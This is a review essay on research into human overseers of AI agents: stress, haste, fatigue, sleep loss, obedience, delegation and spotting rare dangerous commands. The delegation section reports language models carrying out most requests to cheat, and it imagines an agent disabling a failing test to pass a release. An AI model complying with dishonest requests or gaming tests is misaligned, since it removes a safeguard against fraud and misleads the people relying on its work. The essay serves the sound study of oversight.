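In a 2016 meta-analysis, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 experiments with 1,829 participants. According to Dreyer and colleagues, it found that stress increased risk taking in tasks where risks led to lower rewards (d = 0.26) but not in other tasks (d = 0.01). A d of 0.26 means that the group averages differ by 0.26 standard deviations, so the average stressed person takes more risks than about 60% of unstressed people. The pattern looks more like poor judgement than a taste for risk, which should also have increased risk taking when it did no harm.

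Individual studies suggest that stress affects people differently. In the dice game, people whose cortisol rose more did worse. Among the 80 students Dreyer and colleagues tested on a card game, those with large cortisol rises chose more safely than both the other stressed students and the unstressed ones. Gray, Malone and Shields (2025), in *Acute stress differentially influences risky decision-making processes by sex*, found that stress raised risk taking among 147 people, but differently in men and women. Stressed men gave very little extra weight to losses and judged probabilities less well. Stressed women judged probabilities accurately but sought risk when they stood to gain, and their choices were more random. If this result is replicated, an average across both sexes describes neither, though 147 people is a small sample for comparing four groups. Kluwe-Schiavon (2023), in *The Effects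 of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making*, reviewed 27 studies and likewise concluded that effects on non-social decisions depend on sex, timing and a person's usual level of anxiety.

Stress may lead to risky choices by making rewards more tempting. *Effects of acute stress on reward processing* (Schettino, Tarmati and colleagues, 2024) found only weak support for this in people. Acute stress had a marginal effect on how much people valued rewards (g = 0.25, where g is d corrected for small samples) and no effect on how they responded to rewards or learned from them. In rodents, stress greatly reduced responses to rewards (g = −1.43) and sped up learning (g = 1.17). The pooled studies varied widely and showed signs of publication bias, so these averages are uncertain.

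Another explanation is that stress makes people impatient. Psychologists measure impatience by delay discounting, the extent to which a reward loses value because it comes later. They often use the formula

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where a higher k means more impatience. Someone who finds €20 now and €40 in a month equally attractive has a k of 1 per month. Forbes and colleagues pooled 11 experiments with 1,097 participants and found no significant effect of acute stress. The estimate leaned slightly towards impatience (−0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20), but almost vanished when they left out one outlying study (−0.03).

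An earlier meta-analysis (2014) found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience, but most of its studies asked people about stress in their lives instead of inducing it. The link could therefore partly reflect other causes, such as poverty, which can make people both stressed and keen to have money now. The new result weakens the idea that a stressful afternoon makes an executive favour an early release over long-term safety, but it does not rule out an effect of months of strain, which experimenters cannot ethically impose.

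### Memory, attention and flexibility

An overseer also has to keep facts in mind and notice when a situation has changed. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with a total of 2,486 participants. Negative numbers in the table mean that stress worsened performance.

| Ability | How an overseer might use it | Effect of stress (g) | Evidence |
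|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Remembering the start of a script while reading the end | −0.20 | 34 studies, 1,353 people |
| Cognitive flexibility | Dropping the assumption that an alert is another false alarm | −0.30 | 6 studies, 280 people |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring chat messages while reading a command | −0.21 | Part of 22 studies, 1,156 people |
| Response inhibition | Holding back a habitual click on "approve" | +0.30 | Part of the same 22 studies |

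The last row surprisingly suggests that a stressed developer might be better at stopping a reflex, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.57. A related worry is that stress makes people fall back on habits. *Stress and Decision Making* (Porcelli and Delgado, 2017) reports this as an early finding of the field, but Forbes and colleagues point to a recent replication attempt that did not find the effect.

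Stress impaired working memory more when people had more to remember. The effect size was −0.30 for demanding tasks and close to zero (−0.05) for easier ones, so stress should do more harm to an engineer tracing a long script than to one reading a single line. More severe stressors also did more harm. In the best-controlled studies with demanding tasks, the estimate reached −0.52, which means the average stressed person did worse than about 70% of unstressed people.

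Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. Shields and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need 688 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on cognitive inhibition, and 330 for the effect on flexibility. The 51 studies averaged about 49 people each. With so few people, many experiments will miss a real effect, and those that find one will tend to exaggerate it.

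The analysis also casts doubt on cortisol as the cause. A modest 10 mg dose raises cortisol four to five times as much as a typical stressor, yet across all tasks, people who took cortisol did no worse than others. Cortisol may therefore be a useful sign that a stressor worked, but not the main reason performance suffers.

In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) tested the everyday decision skills of 119 students. The test checks, for example, whether people give the same answer when a question emphasises benefits as when it emphasises drawbacks, and whether they know the limits of their own knowledge. Students who had just been through a group version of the mock interview scored about 0.41 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The plausible range was 0.03 to 0.79, so the benefit could be tiny. Scores also varied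 more among the stressed students, which suggests that stress helped some of them and not others.

### The inverted-U curve

The Yerkes–Dodson law, a popular explanation for such mixed results, grew out of experiments on punishment and learning in mice. Textbooks often draw it as an inverted U, with performance rising and then falling as arousal increases, which implies that a moderate amount of stress is best. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published the experiments in 1908, did not measure arousal. They trained mice to choose a white box over a black one, gave them an electric shock for each mistake, and counted how many attempts the mice needed to learn the rule. Medium shocks worked best when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the difference was obvious, the mice learned faster the stronger the shock. Psychologists later turned these results into a general curve of human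 arousal and performance.

The curve is also hard to test unless someone says in advance where the peak lies. If an engineer does badly, a defender of the curve can blame either too much stress or too little. Some studies have found the curve. Dreyer and colleagues cite one in which women chose most safely on the card game after a moderate rise in cortisol, but men showed no such pattern. This is too little evidence to justify keeping overseers under pressure to sharpen their judgement.

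### From student volunteers to professionals

The participants in these experiments are young and healthy. The average ages in the delay-discounting studies ran from about 19 to 28, and Dreyer and colleagues excluded regular smokers and anyone with severe depression. Such restrictions make an effect of stress easier to detect, but they leave out people such as tired, middle-aged doctors with long experience of emergencies.

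The stress is also mild, since a volunteer who does badly in a mock interview suffers no harm to their career. Judging by the trend that Shields and colleagues found, a more severe threat would impair memory more. But professionals' training and experience of similar threats may protect them, so student results could overstate or understate the effect on an on-call engineer. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, a study of military parachute jumps, found that cadets did better on an attention test after jumping. People often improve when they repeat such a test, and the task was fairly basic, so the gain does not show that danger improves complex judgement.

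Most experiments also separate the source of stress from the decision. The student gives a speech and then plays an unrelated game. For the engineer, the possible breach is both the source of the stress and the problem to solve. Stress might then focus the engineer's attention on the right thing, or make it harder to consider that their first explanation is wrong.

Finally, players in a dice game know the odds, whereas the engineer's main job is to work out whether the alert is real. A gambling experiment can show that stress changes how people use known probabilities, but not whether a specialist under stress reads a log correctly. To find that out, researchers would have to put specialists under stress and give them logs for which the correct reading is already known.

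### Speed and accuracy

Time pressure can cause errors even in calm people. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence.

Suppose a developer is judging whether a command is dangerous. Each moment of reading adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. The running total starts at zero, and the developer decides "dangerous" if it reaches an upper threshold, a, and "safe" if it reaches a lower one, −a. The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up in the right direction. The noise, s, is the size of the random movements around that average. If the thresholds are close to zero, the developer decides quickly, but a short run of misleading evidence can push the total over the wrong threshold.

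The model gives exact results:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. In the table, the noise is fixed at 1 and time is in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Drift | Threshold | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
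| Very careful | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1.93 |
| Poor evidence, or a tired reader | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |

Halving the threshold lets the developer decide more than three times as fast but more than doubles the errors. The hurried developer and the tired one make equally many errors and differ only in speed. An employer who records decision times as well as errors could therefore see who needs more time and who needs better information or sleep. But if the approval window does not show what a script does, the drift is zero, and the developer is wrong half the time however long they look.

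If nearly every earlier command was safe, the developer may expect the next one to be safe too and start halfway to the "safe" threshold. At the normal pace, they would then miss 36% of dangerous commands instead of 12%, and wrongly stop only 3% of safe ones. Starting closer to "safe" in this model corresponds to using a stricter criterion for stopping, and a reassuring recommendation from an AI system could have the same effect.

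The model is a good fit for quick judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. Reviewing a command takes longer and involves several steps, so the percentages are only illustrative. In some experiments, telling people to hurry also lowered the drift, which would make haste more harmful than the table suggests.

### Experts with little time

Some professionals seem to decide well in seconds. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In about 80% of cases, the commanders had not compared options at all. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises a type of situation, and a suitable action comes to mind. They imagine carrying it out, and if they foresee a problem, they adjust the action or consider another.

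The drift-diffusion model could explain how this works. An expert who gets twice as much evidence from each glance has a drift of 2. With the hurried threshold of 0.5, the expert makes errors 12% of the time, the same rate as the developer at a normal pace, but decides in a quarter of the time. However, Klein relied on the commanders' own memories, and nobody could check whether a different choice would have been better.

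Chess is useful for studying decisions under time pressure because researchers can judge the quality of each move. Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall (1988) found that strong players' moves were almost as good in blitz games, at about six seconds a move, as in slow ones, while weaker players' moves got worse. Bruce Burns (2004) found that differences in blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings at slow chess. But Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that even grandmasters made more blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. These findings are compatible, because the best players can remain the best under time pressure even if everyone plays worse.

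*Stress potentiates decision biases* (Yu, 2016) proposes that stress shifts people from deliberation to intuition. If so, how much stress harms their judgement depends on how good their intuition is. Klein and Kahneman (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition: the environment must be regular enough to learn, and the person must have had the chance to learn it through practice and feedback. A chess player learns of a blunder within a few moves, but a developer who approves a harmful command may never find out, and the next version of the agent may fail in new ways. Years of approving commands could therefore make developers faster and more confident without making them better at spotting dangerous ones.

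### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears down a person's judgement, even within a single morning. The best-known evidence for it comes from a 2011 study in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of refusing.

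Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Andreas Glöckner (2016) suggested another possible cause: favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly cases that end in refusal. His simulations showed that such sensible planning could produce part of the drop in favourable rulings. The judges may still have been tired, but the study cannot show how much this changed their rulings.

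The evidence for ego depletion, the theory behind the idea, is weaker. The theory holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just resisted a temptation will give up sooner on the next task. A 2010 meta-analysis found a substantial effect (d = 0.62), but later analyses suggested that journals had published mainly positive results. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2021 project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people found an effect of 0.06. A smaller project the same year did report an effect, but only of about 0.1, so if the resource exists, short laboratory tasks seem to deplete it very little.

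Some proponents thought the resource was blood glucose. *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (2016) found that people with low blood glucose decide more intuitively, but only when the decision is unrelated to food. This is a reason for overseers to avoid working hungry, but it does not show that making decisions uses up their judgement.

Healthcare records allow larger tests on professionals. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2014) studied almost 22,000 visits for respiratory infections in the United States and found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a clinic session went on. A 2019 study of a Scottish telephone helpline found that nurses became more cautious the longer they had worked since their last break. Decision fatigue could explain both results, but so could other factors, such as doctors running late or different patients coming at different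 times.

David Andersson and colleagues tested for decision fatigue in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025). They used records from a Swedish telephone advice service, where scheduling made the nurses' level of fatigue close to random for some calls. They predicted in advance that tired nurses would rely more on their personal defaults and rate cases as more urgent, but neither happened. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under the decision-fatigue hypothesis.

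This is better evidence than the parole study, because the researchers fixed their predictions in advance and the comparison was closer to fair. Sleep loss and very long shifts may still do harm that a normal day does not, so the result does not mean that nurses can work indefinitely. It also leaves open how serious approval fatigue is, because each caller tells a nurse something new, whereas an agent's requests may be nearly identical.

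## Experiments on moral conduct under pressure and delegation

Most experiments on stress and speed measure how accurately people judge. They do not test whether pressure also changes what people are willing to do, such as approving a command they know is dangerous. To test this, psychologists have given volunteers hypothetical moral dilemmas, offered them small sums for lying, and in a few cases led them to believe they were hurting someone.

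### Moral judgement and moral conduct

Moral judgement is a person's opinion about what someone ought to do, while moral conduct is what the person does when the choice is real. A questionnaire can measure judgement in a few minutes, but an employer who relies on an overseer needs to know how that person will act, which can be quite different from how they judge.

Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets (2018) compared real and hypothetical choices in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They showed some participants a cage with five mice and a cage with one, and explained that a machine would soon give the five a painful electric shock. By pressing a button, the participant could send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Of the people who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. The participants'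 earlier answers to a set of standard written dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

People can also overestimate their generosity. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let volunteers give up money to spare someone else electric shocks. Those who believed the choice was real kept far more money than people who only imagined the choice expected to keep. An employer may therefore learn little by asking engineers whether they would stop an expensive test.

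### Stress and moral dilemmas

In a common experimental dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push one person in front of it. Philosophers call pushing the utilitarian answer because it leads to the fewest deaths. Farid Youssef and colleagues (2012) put some of their 65 volunteers through a stressful mock interview, and these volunteers gave fewer utilitarian answers to such dilemmas. In *It's Harder to Push, When I Have to Push Hard*, Weippert, Rickler and colleagues (2018) had 32 men judge dilemmas while cycling, and those who cycled at high intensity were also less inclined to sacrifice one person for several.

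Philosophers disagree about the right answer, so it is hard to say whether these people became more or less ethical. Overseers also seldom face such a choice. They more often have to weigh their own convenience or their employer's profit against other people's safety. Some researchers use everyday dilemmas that are closer to this, but their results conflict. Starcke and colleagues (2011) found no overall effect of stress among 40 volunteers, although those whose cortisol rose more gave more selfish answers to emotional dilemmas. Singer and colleagues (2017) found that stressed young men gave more altruistic answers than unstressed ones.

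Bernadette von Dawans and colleagues (2012) measured men's conduct in games played for real money. Men who had first been stressed by a group version of the mock interview shared more money and repaid a partner's trust more often than men who had not been stressed. This counts against the view that stress simply makes people selfish. But a partner in a game may be easier to care about than a customer the engineer will never meet.

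### Time pressure and honesty

To measure honesty, researchers often ask people to roll a die in private and pay them more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5 across a group, so a much higher average reveals cheating.

In *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, Shaul Shalvi, Ori Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer (2012) used this method in two experiments with 72 people each. In the first, participants rolled three times but were supposed to report only the first roll. A higher second or third roll gave them an excuse to report that number. People with 20 seconds to answer reported higher numbers than people without a limit, but both groups seemed to cheat. In the second experiment, participants rolled only once, which removed the excuse. Those with eight seconds reported an average of about 4.4, and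 those without a limit about 3.4. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves, and that they need time to overcome it.

A 2019 meta-analysis led by the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis partly supported this idea. It covered 73 comparisons with 12,711 people, in which researchers had used time pressure or other methods to make people rely on intuition. When no identifiable person would suffer from a lie, relying on intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.46, which would raise a 20% rate of lying to about 27%. When the lie harmed a specific person, relying on intuition had no significant effect. The results varied a lot between experiments, and few experiments had a specific victim.

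Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated the second die experiment twice, first with 428 people in large groups and then with 297 in small groups, which was closer to the original procedure. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either test. The data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect than if it increased cheating in the first test, and about 10 times as likely in the second. The samples were much larger than the original ones, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so the original result was probably an overestimate or specific to its setting.

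The best reason to give overseers more time is therefore that they will judge more accurately. The evidence that haste makes them dishonest is weak and concerns decisions that take seconds. An engineer with 30 minutes to investigate an alert has plenty of time to resist a selfish impulse or to rationalize acting on it.

### Sleep loss and moral reasoning

Some of the most severe tests of sleep loss come from Norwegian military academies, where field exercises allow cadets very little sleep. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) gave 71 cadets five written dilemmas when rested and again after five nights of about two and a half hours' sleep. Some cadets took the rested test first and others the sleep-deprived one, so practice could not explain the difference between the two sets of answers.

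The main measure was the P-score, which reflects how much weight people give to principles such as justice when they rank reasons for a decision. Rested cadets averaged about 35. Without sleep, they relied much less on principles and more on established rules and norms. For an overseer, this shift could be harmless if the rules are good, but it would be more dangerous if an AI system did something that no rule covers.

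The cadets who scored highest when rested also had the largest drops in score when short of sleep. This may be because sophisticated reasoning depends more on sleep than simple reasoning does. But the pattern may partly reflect regression to the mean, in which top scorers on one test tend to score lower on another because their high scores were partly luck.

*Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* examined a milder schedule, similar to ordinary shift work. Participants again had lower P-scores and relied more on norms at night, but their P-scores fell considerably less than the cadets' did. An on-call engineer who has worked a few nights resembles these participants more than soldiers at the end of a week-long exercise.

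In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), Killgore and colleagues asked 26 healthy adults whether various actions were "appropriate", first when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Participants answered more slowly the second time. According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, Killgore said that the delay was specific to dilemmas involving personal harm and that participants also became more permissive, but he did not think sleep loss had made their moral beliefs worse. Because everyone took the rested test first, familiarity with the task might also have influenced the second set of answers.

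Sleep loss may do more damage earlier, before a person starts to reason about a dilemma. A short review in *Battlefield ethics training* links it to a reduced ability to recognise that a moral issue exists. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, tested a similar ability in a ship simulator. After a briefing and 20 minutes of planning, 62 cadets had 10 minutes to list every moral and tactical problem that might arise in the operation. A typical moral problem was how to avoid civilian casualties when using artillery. Three experts, who did not know which cadets had slept, then rated the answers.

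| Problems foreseen per cadet | Rested | After five days with about 2.5 hours' sleep a day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 2.96 | 2.02 | −32% |
| Tactical | 4.70 | 3.51 | −25% |

The cadets' ability to foresee tactical and moral problems declined by similar amounts. A lack of conscience would not explain the missing tactical problems, so there is little need to use it to explain the missing moral ones. The problems they did list were not significantly less important on average, perhaps because training had made it automatic to think of the most obvious ones. An exhausted overseer might likewise remember the standard risks of a coding agent but fail to think of an unusual one.

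All of these studies measured what people said or wrote. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes an experiment on conduct, in which people cheated more after sleeping five to six hours a night for a week. Many employees sleep that little in a busy month, so this result could matter more to AI companies than the military studies do. However, the review found few studies of ethical decisions, and one experiment on cheating is a weak basis for a rule about working hours.

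### Orders to do harm

A Norwegian military experiment published in 2001 came much closer to a real moral emergency. Young lieutenants, severely stressed and short of sleep, were ordered to fire live ammunition at dummies, but the targets turned out to be people. Of the lieutenants, 59% fired, though the organisers must have made the weapons safe beforehand. The other 41% all said they held their fire because they had noticed people in the target area. Only one of them tried to warn the others.

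The 59% is not a reliable measure of obedience, because some of those who fired may not have noticed the people. All the lieutenants were also exhausted, so the results do not show how many rested ones would have fired. The silence of those who did not fire is more revealing. They had seen the danger and made the right decision for themselves, but almost none of them acted to prevent the harm their colleagues might do. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to run a dangerous test but tells nobody would leave the next shift free to run it.

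Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s tested whether people would refuse an authority. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, 450 volts. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to 450 volts. Historians have since found that many volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact figures deserve caution. But the difference between the two versions suggests that open refusal by some people makes it easier for others to refuse.

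In a more realistic test, a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one set out to do it before an observer stopped them. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) used a familiar drug and let nurses talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Knowing what an overdose would do and having someone to ask could explain the difference, even if the nurses in the second study were no braver. An AI company could likewise make sure its engineers know what harm an instruction could cause and have colleagues to consult.

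### How instructions to a machine affect honesty

An overseer often instructs an AI agent as well as checking its work. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether the form of those instructions affects people's honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them, instructing it in one of three ways. The results were very similar in two experiments, with 597 and 801 people.

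| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| Through a machine, with an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think the pattern arises because most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid doing so, whereas turning a dial towards "maximize profit" never requires spelling out the lie. This explanation does not fully account for the drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected, since an explicit rule leaves little room for denial.

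The dial probably exaggerates the difference. It had seven positions, and if only the accuracy end counted as honest, a person turning it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or machines reported, and when they changed the dial's labels. In the second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so whatever the form of instruction.

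Setting the dial resembles how people instruct AI agents at work. A manager who tells an agent to "get the release through testing by Friday" has set a goal without saying what the agent may do to meet it. If the agent disables a failing test, the manager can sincerely say that nobody asked for that. Requiring managers to list what the agent may and may not do would make such requests harder to deny, but it would also make agents somewhat less convenient.

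In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In a further experiment on declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income than they wanted humans to declare (82.9% versus 85.0%).

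The agents' compliance differed much more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. If 15 of every 100 people asked for full cheating, roughly the share in the die task, human agents would carry out about four to six of the requests and the models about 14.

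The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. Köbis and colleagues reduced compliance with requests to cheat by adding warnings. The most effective warning forbade the specific form of cheating and appeared at the end of the user's own instructions, but a dishonest user would be unlikely to add it.

The human refusals matter for oversight because they are an informal safeguard. A manager who asks an employee to hide a failed safety test risks a refusal, and perhaps a report to someone more senior. If an AI agent does the employee's job, that risk may disappear, and more depends on the conscience of the person giving the instructions. Die rolls and small tax payments are very different from safety tests, but the people who refused gave up some of their own money.

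### Responsibility when a machine narrows the choice

People gave instructions to a machine in the die experiments, but a machine can also limit what people can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined whether such limits make overseers feel less responsible. They showed 274 people videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

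People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood the situation less well. These ratings did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. Accuracy in the first nine situations improved only when a single action remained. An AI system that removes bad options but leaves at least two might therefore preserve people's sense of responsibility, but in this experiment such limits brought no measurable gain in safety.

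Participants could always reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions. Rejection could not save the drone, so Sterz and colleagues call it a pseudo-option. People left with one real option were therefore right to feel less responsible. The paper's abstract reports that ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not change between groups, but its results include a significant difference in those ratings between people with one option and people with six.

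Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only after the flights, so they did not test whether people who feel less responsible take less care. Participants given one action decided faster, but they also had less to read, so their speed may not mean they took less care. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the number of options the same and telling only some overseers that they will have to answer for the result.

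### Professionals and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that treats people unfairly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

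Some professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the bias against men but not the bias towards Germans, and the generic system turned the gender bias into a bias against women. The warning seems to have had little effect, although the professionals did not rely much on the AI anyway. Even when the AI system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

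The professionals' own preferences, which they had stated before the task, also influenced which applicants they chose, just as much with either AI system as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as people overriding fair advice to suit their own biases. It may be more accurate to say that they discriminated as they would have anyway, while the advice moved their choices partway towards its recommendations. A bank that adds a human reviewer to a discriminatory system could therefore have two sources of bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which is a fair conclusion for reviewers who get no clear rule about when to disagree.

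Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest a possible motive. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent 1,411 people, and interviews record only what people say they do. But if their attitude is common, a company's instructions may affect fairness more than its reviewers' private values.

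### Conscience, attention and incentives

A bad outcome is evidence of poor ethical readiness only if the overseer had the knowledge and power to prevent it. The naval cadets who foresaw fewer moral problems lacked the knowledge, and some of the lieutenants who fired may have lacked it too. Their failures are closer to lapses of attention, and sleep would do more to prevent them than ethics training. The drone overseers who had only one available action lacked the power to change the outcome.

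The die experiments concern incentives and design. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to different forms of instruction in their first experiment, so those who used the dial probably had no worse characters than those who wrote rules. An employer might reduce the problem by recruiting only unusually honest managers, but changing the form of instruction would affect everyone.

The people who refused to cheat as agents are the clearest evidence of ethical readiness, because they understood the request and lost money by refusing. The lieutenants who held their fire without warning anyone may show the limits of that readiness, unless they had no time to speak. The professionals' deference to their employers is harder to classify, since it could reflect weak commitment to fairness, fear for their jobs, or a sincere belief that the company should decide.

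A company that tests its engineers on commands with known answers could ask them to write down what each command would do before they decide whether to approve it. Their descriptions would help distinguish engineers who missed a danger from those who noticed it and approved the command anyway. The company could also set the test up so that half the engineers would lose a small bonus by refusing and the other half would lose nothing. Comparing how often the engineers in each half refused, among those who described the danger correctly, would show how much the bonus affects their conduct.

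## Experiments on noticing rare dangerous actions

An engineer has to notice that a command is dangerous before conscience or a bonus can affect the decision to approve it. This is hard because nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless and the dangerous ones aren't marked. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how people look for rare signals, and in 2026 Anthropic tested the same ability with a coding agent's commands. Most people in that test approved a dangerous command, but the reason is less clear.

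### Watching for rare signals

The research began with British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more submarines they missed, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, which led to his clock experiments. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. In later experiments by others, at least half of the loss occurred within 15 minutes.

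Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

People find keeping watch hard, even though it looks restful. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm and colleagues report that it makes people less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult. Grier and colleagues (2003) also describe a high mental workload and attribute failures to a loss of mental resources rather than to drowsiness.

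Researchers still disagree about whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded that the criterion consistently becomes stricter and that sensitivity often stays the same. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analysed 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell too. Critics replied in 2016 that because people make almost no false alarms in many modern tasks, a stricter criterion can lower only the hit rate, which looks like lost sensitivity. Some recent analyses instead point to lapses, when the person is not paying attention at all.

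Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and argued that people's criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter because they start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

Mackworth's signals also lasted only a moment, whereas a command stays on the screen until the developer answers. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not get worse at detecting signals that stay visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also distinguishes brief signals from medical images, which remain until the reader moves on. Approving commands is closer to reading such images than to watching for Mackworth's signals.

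### Searching for rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the volunteers found about 93% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did.

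The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer who watches for deleted files might similarly overlook a command that changes who can log in.

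Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested experts in a hospital because players of a game lose nothing by missing a target. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to the news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but the result is evidence that the effect is not just carelessness by volunteers.

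One explanation is again that people change their criterion for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people make fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and decide sooner that nothing is there.

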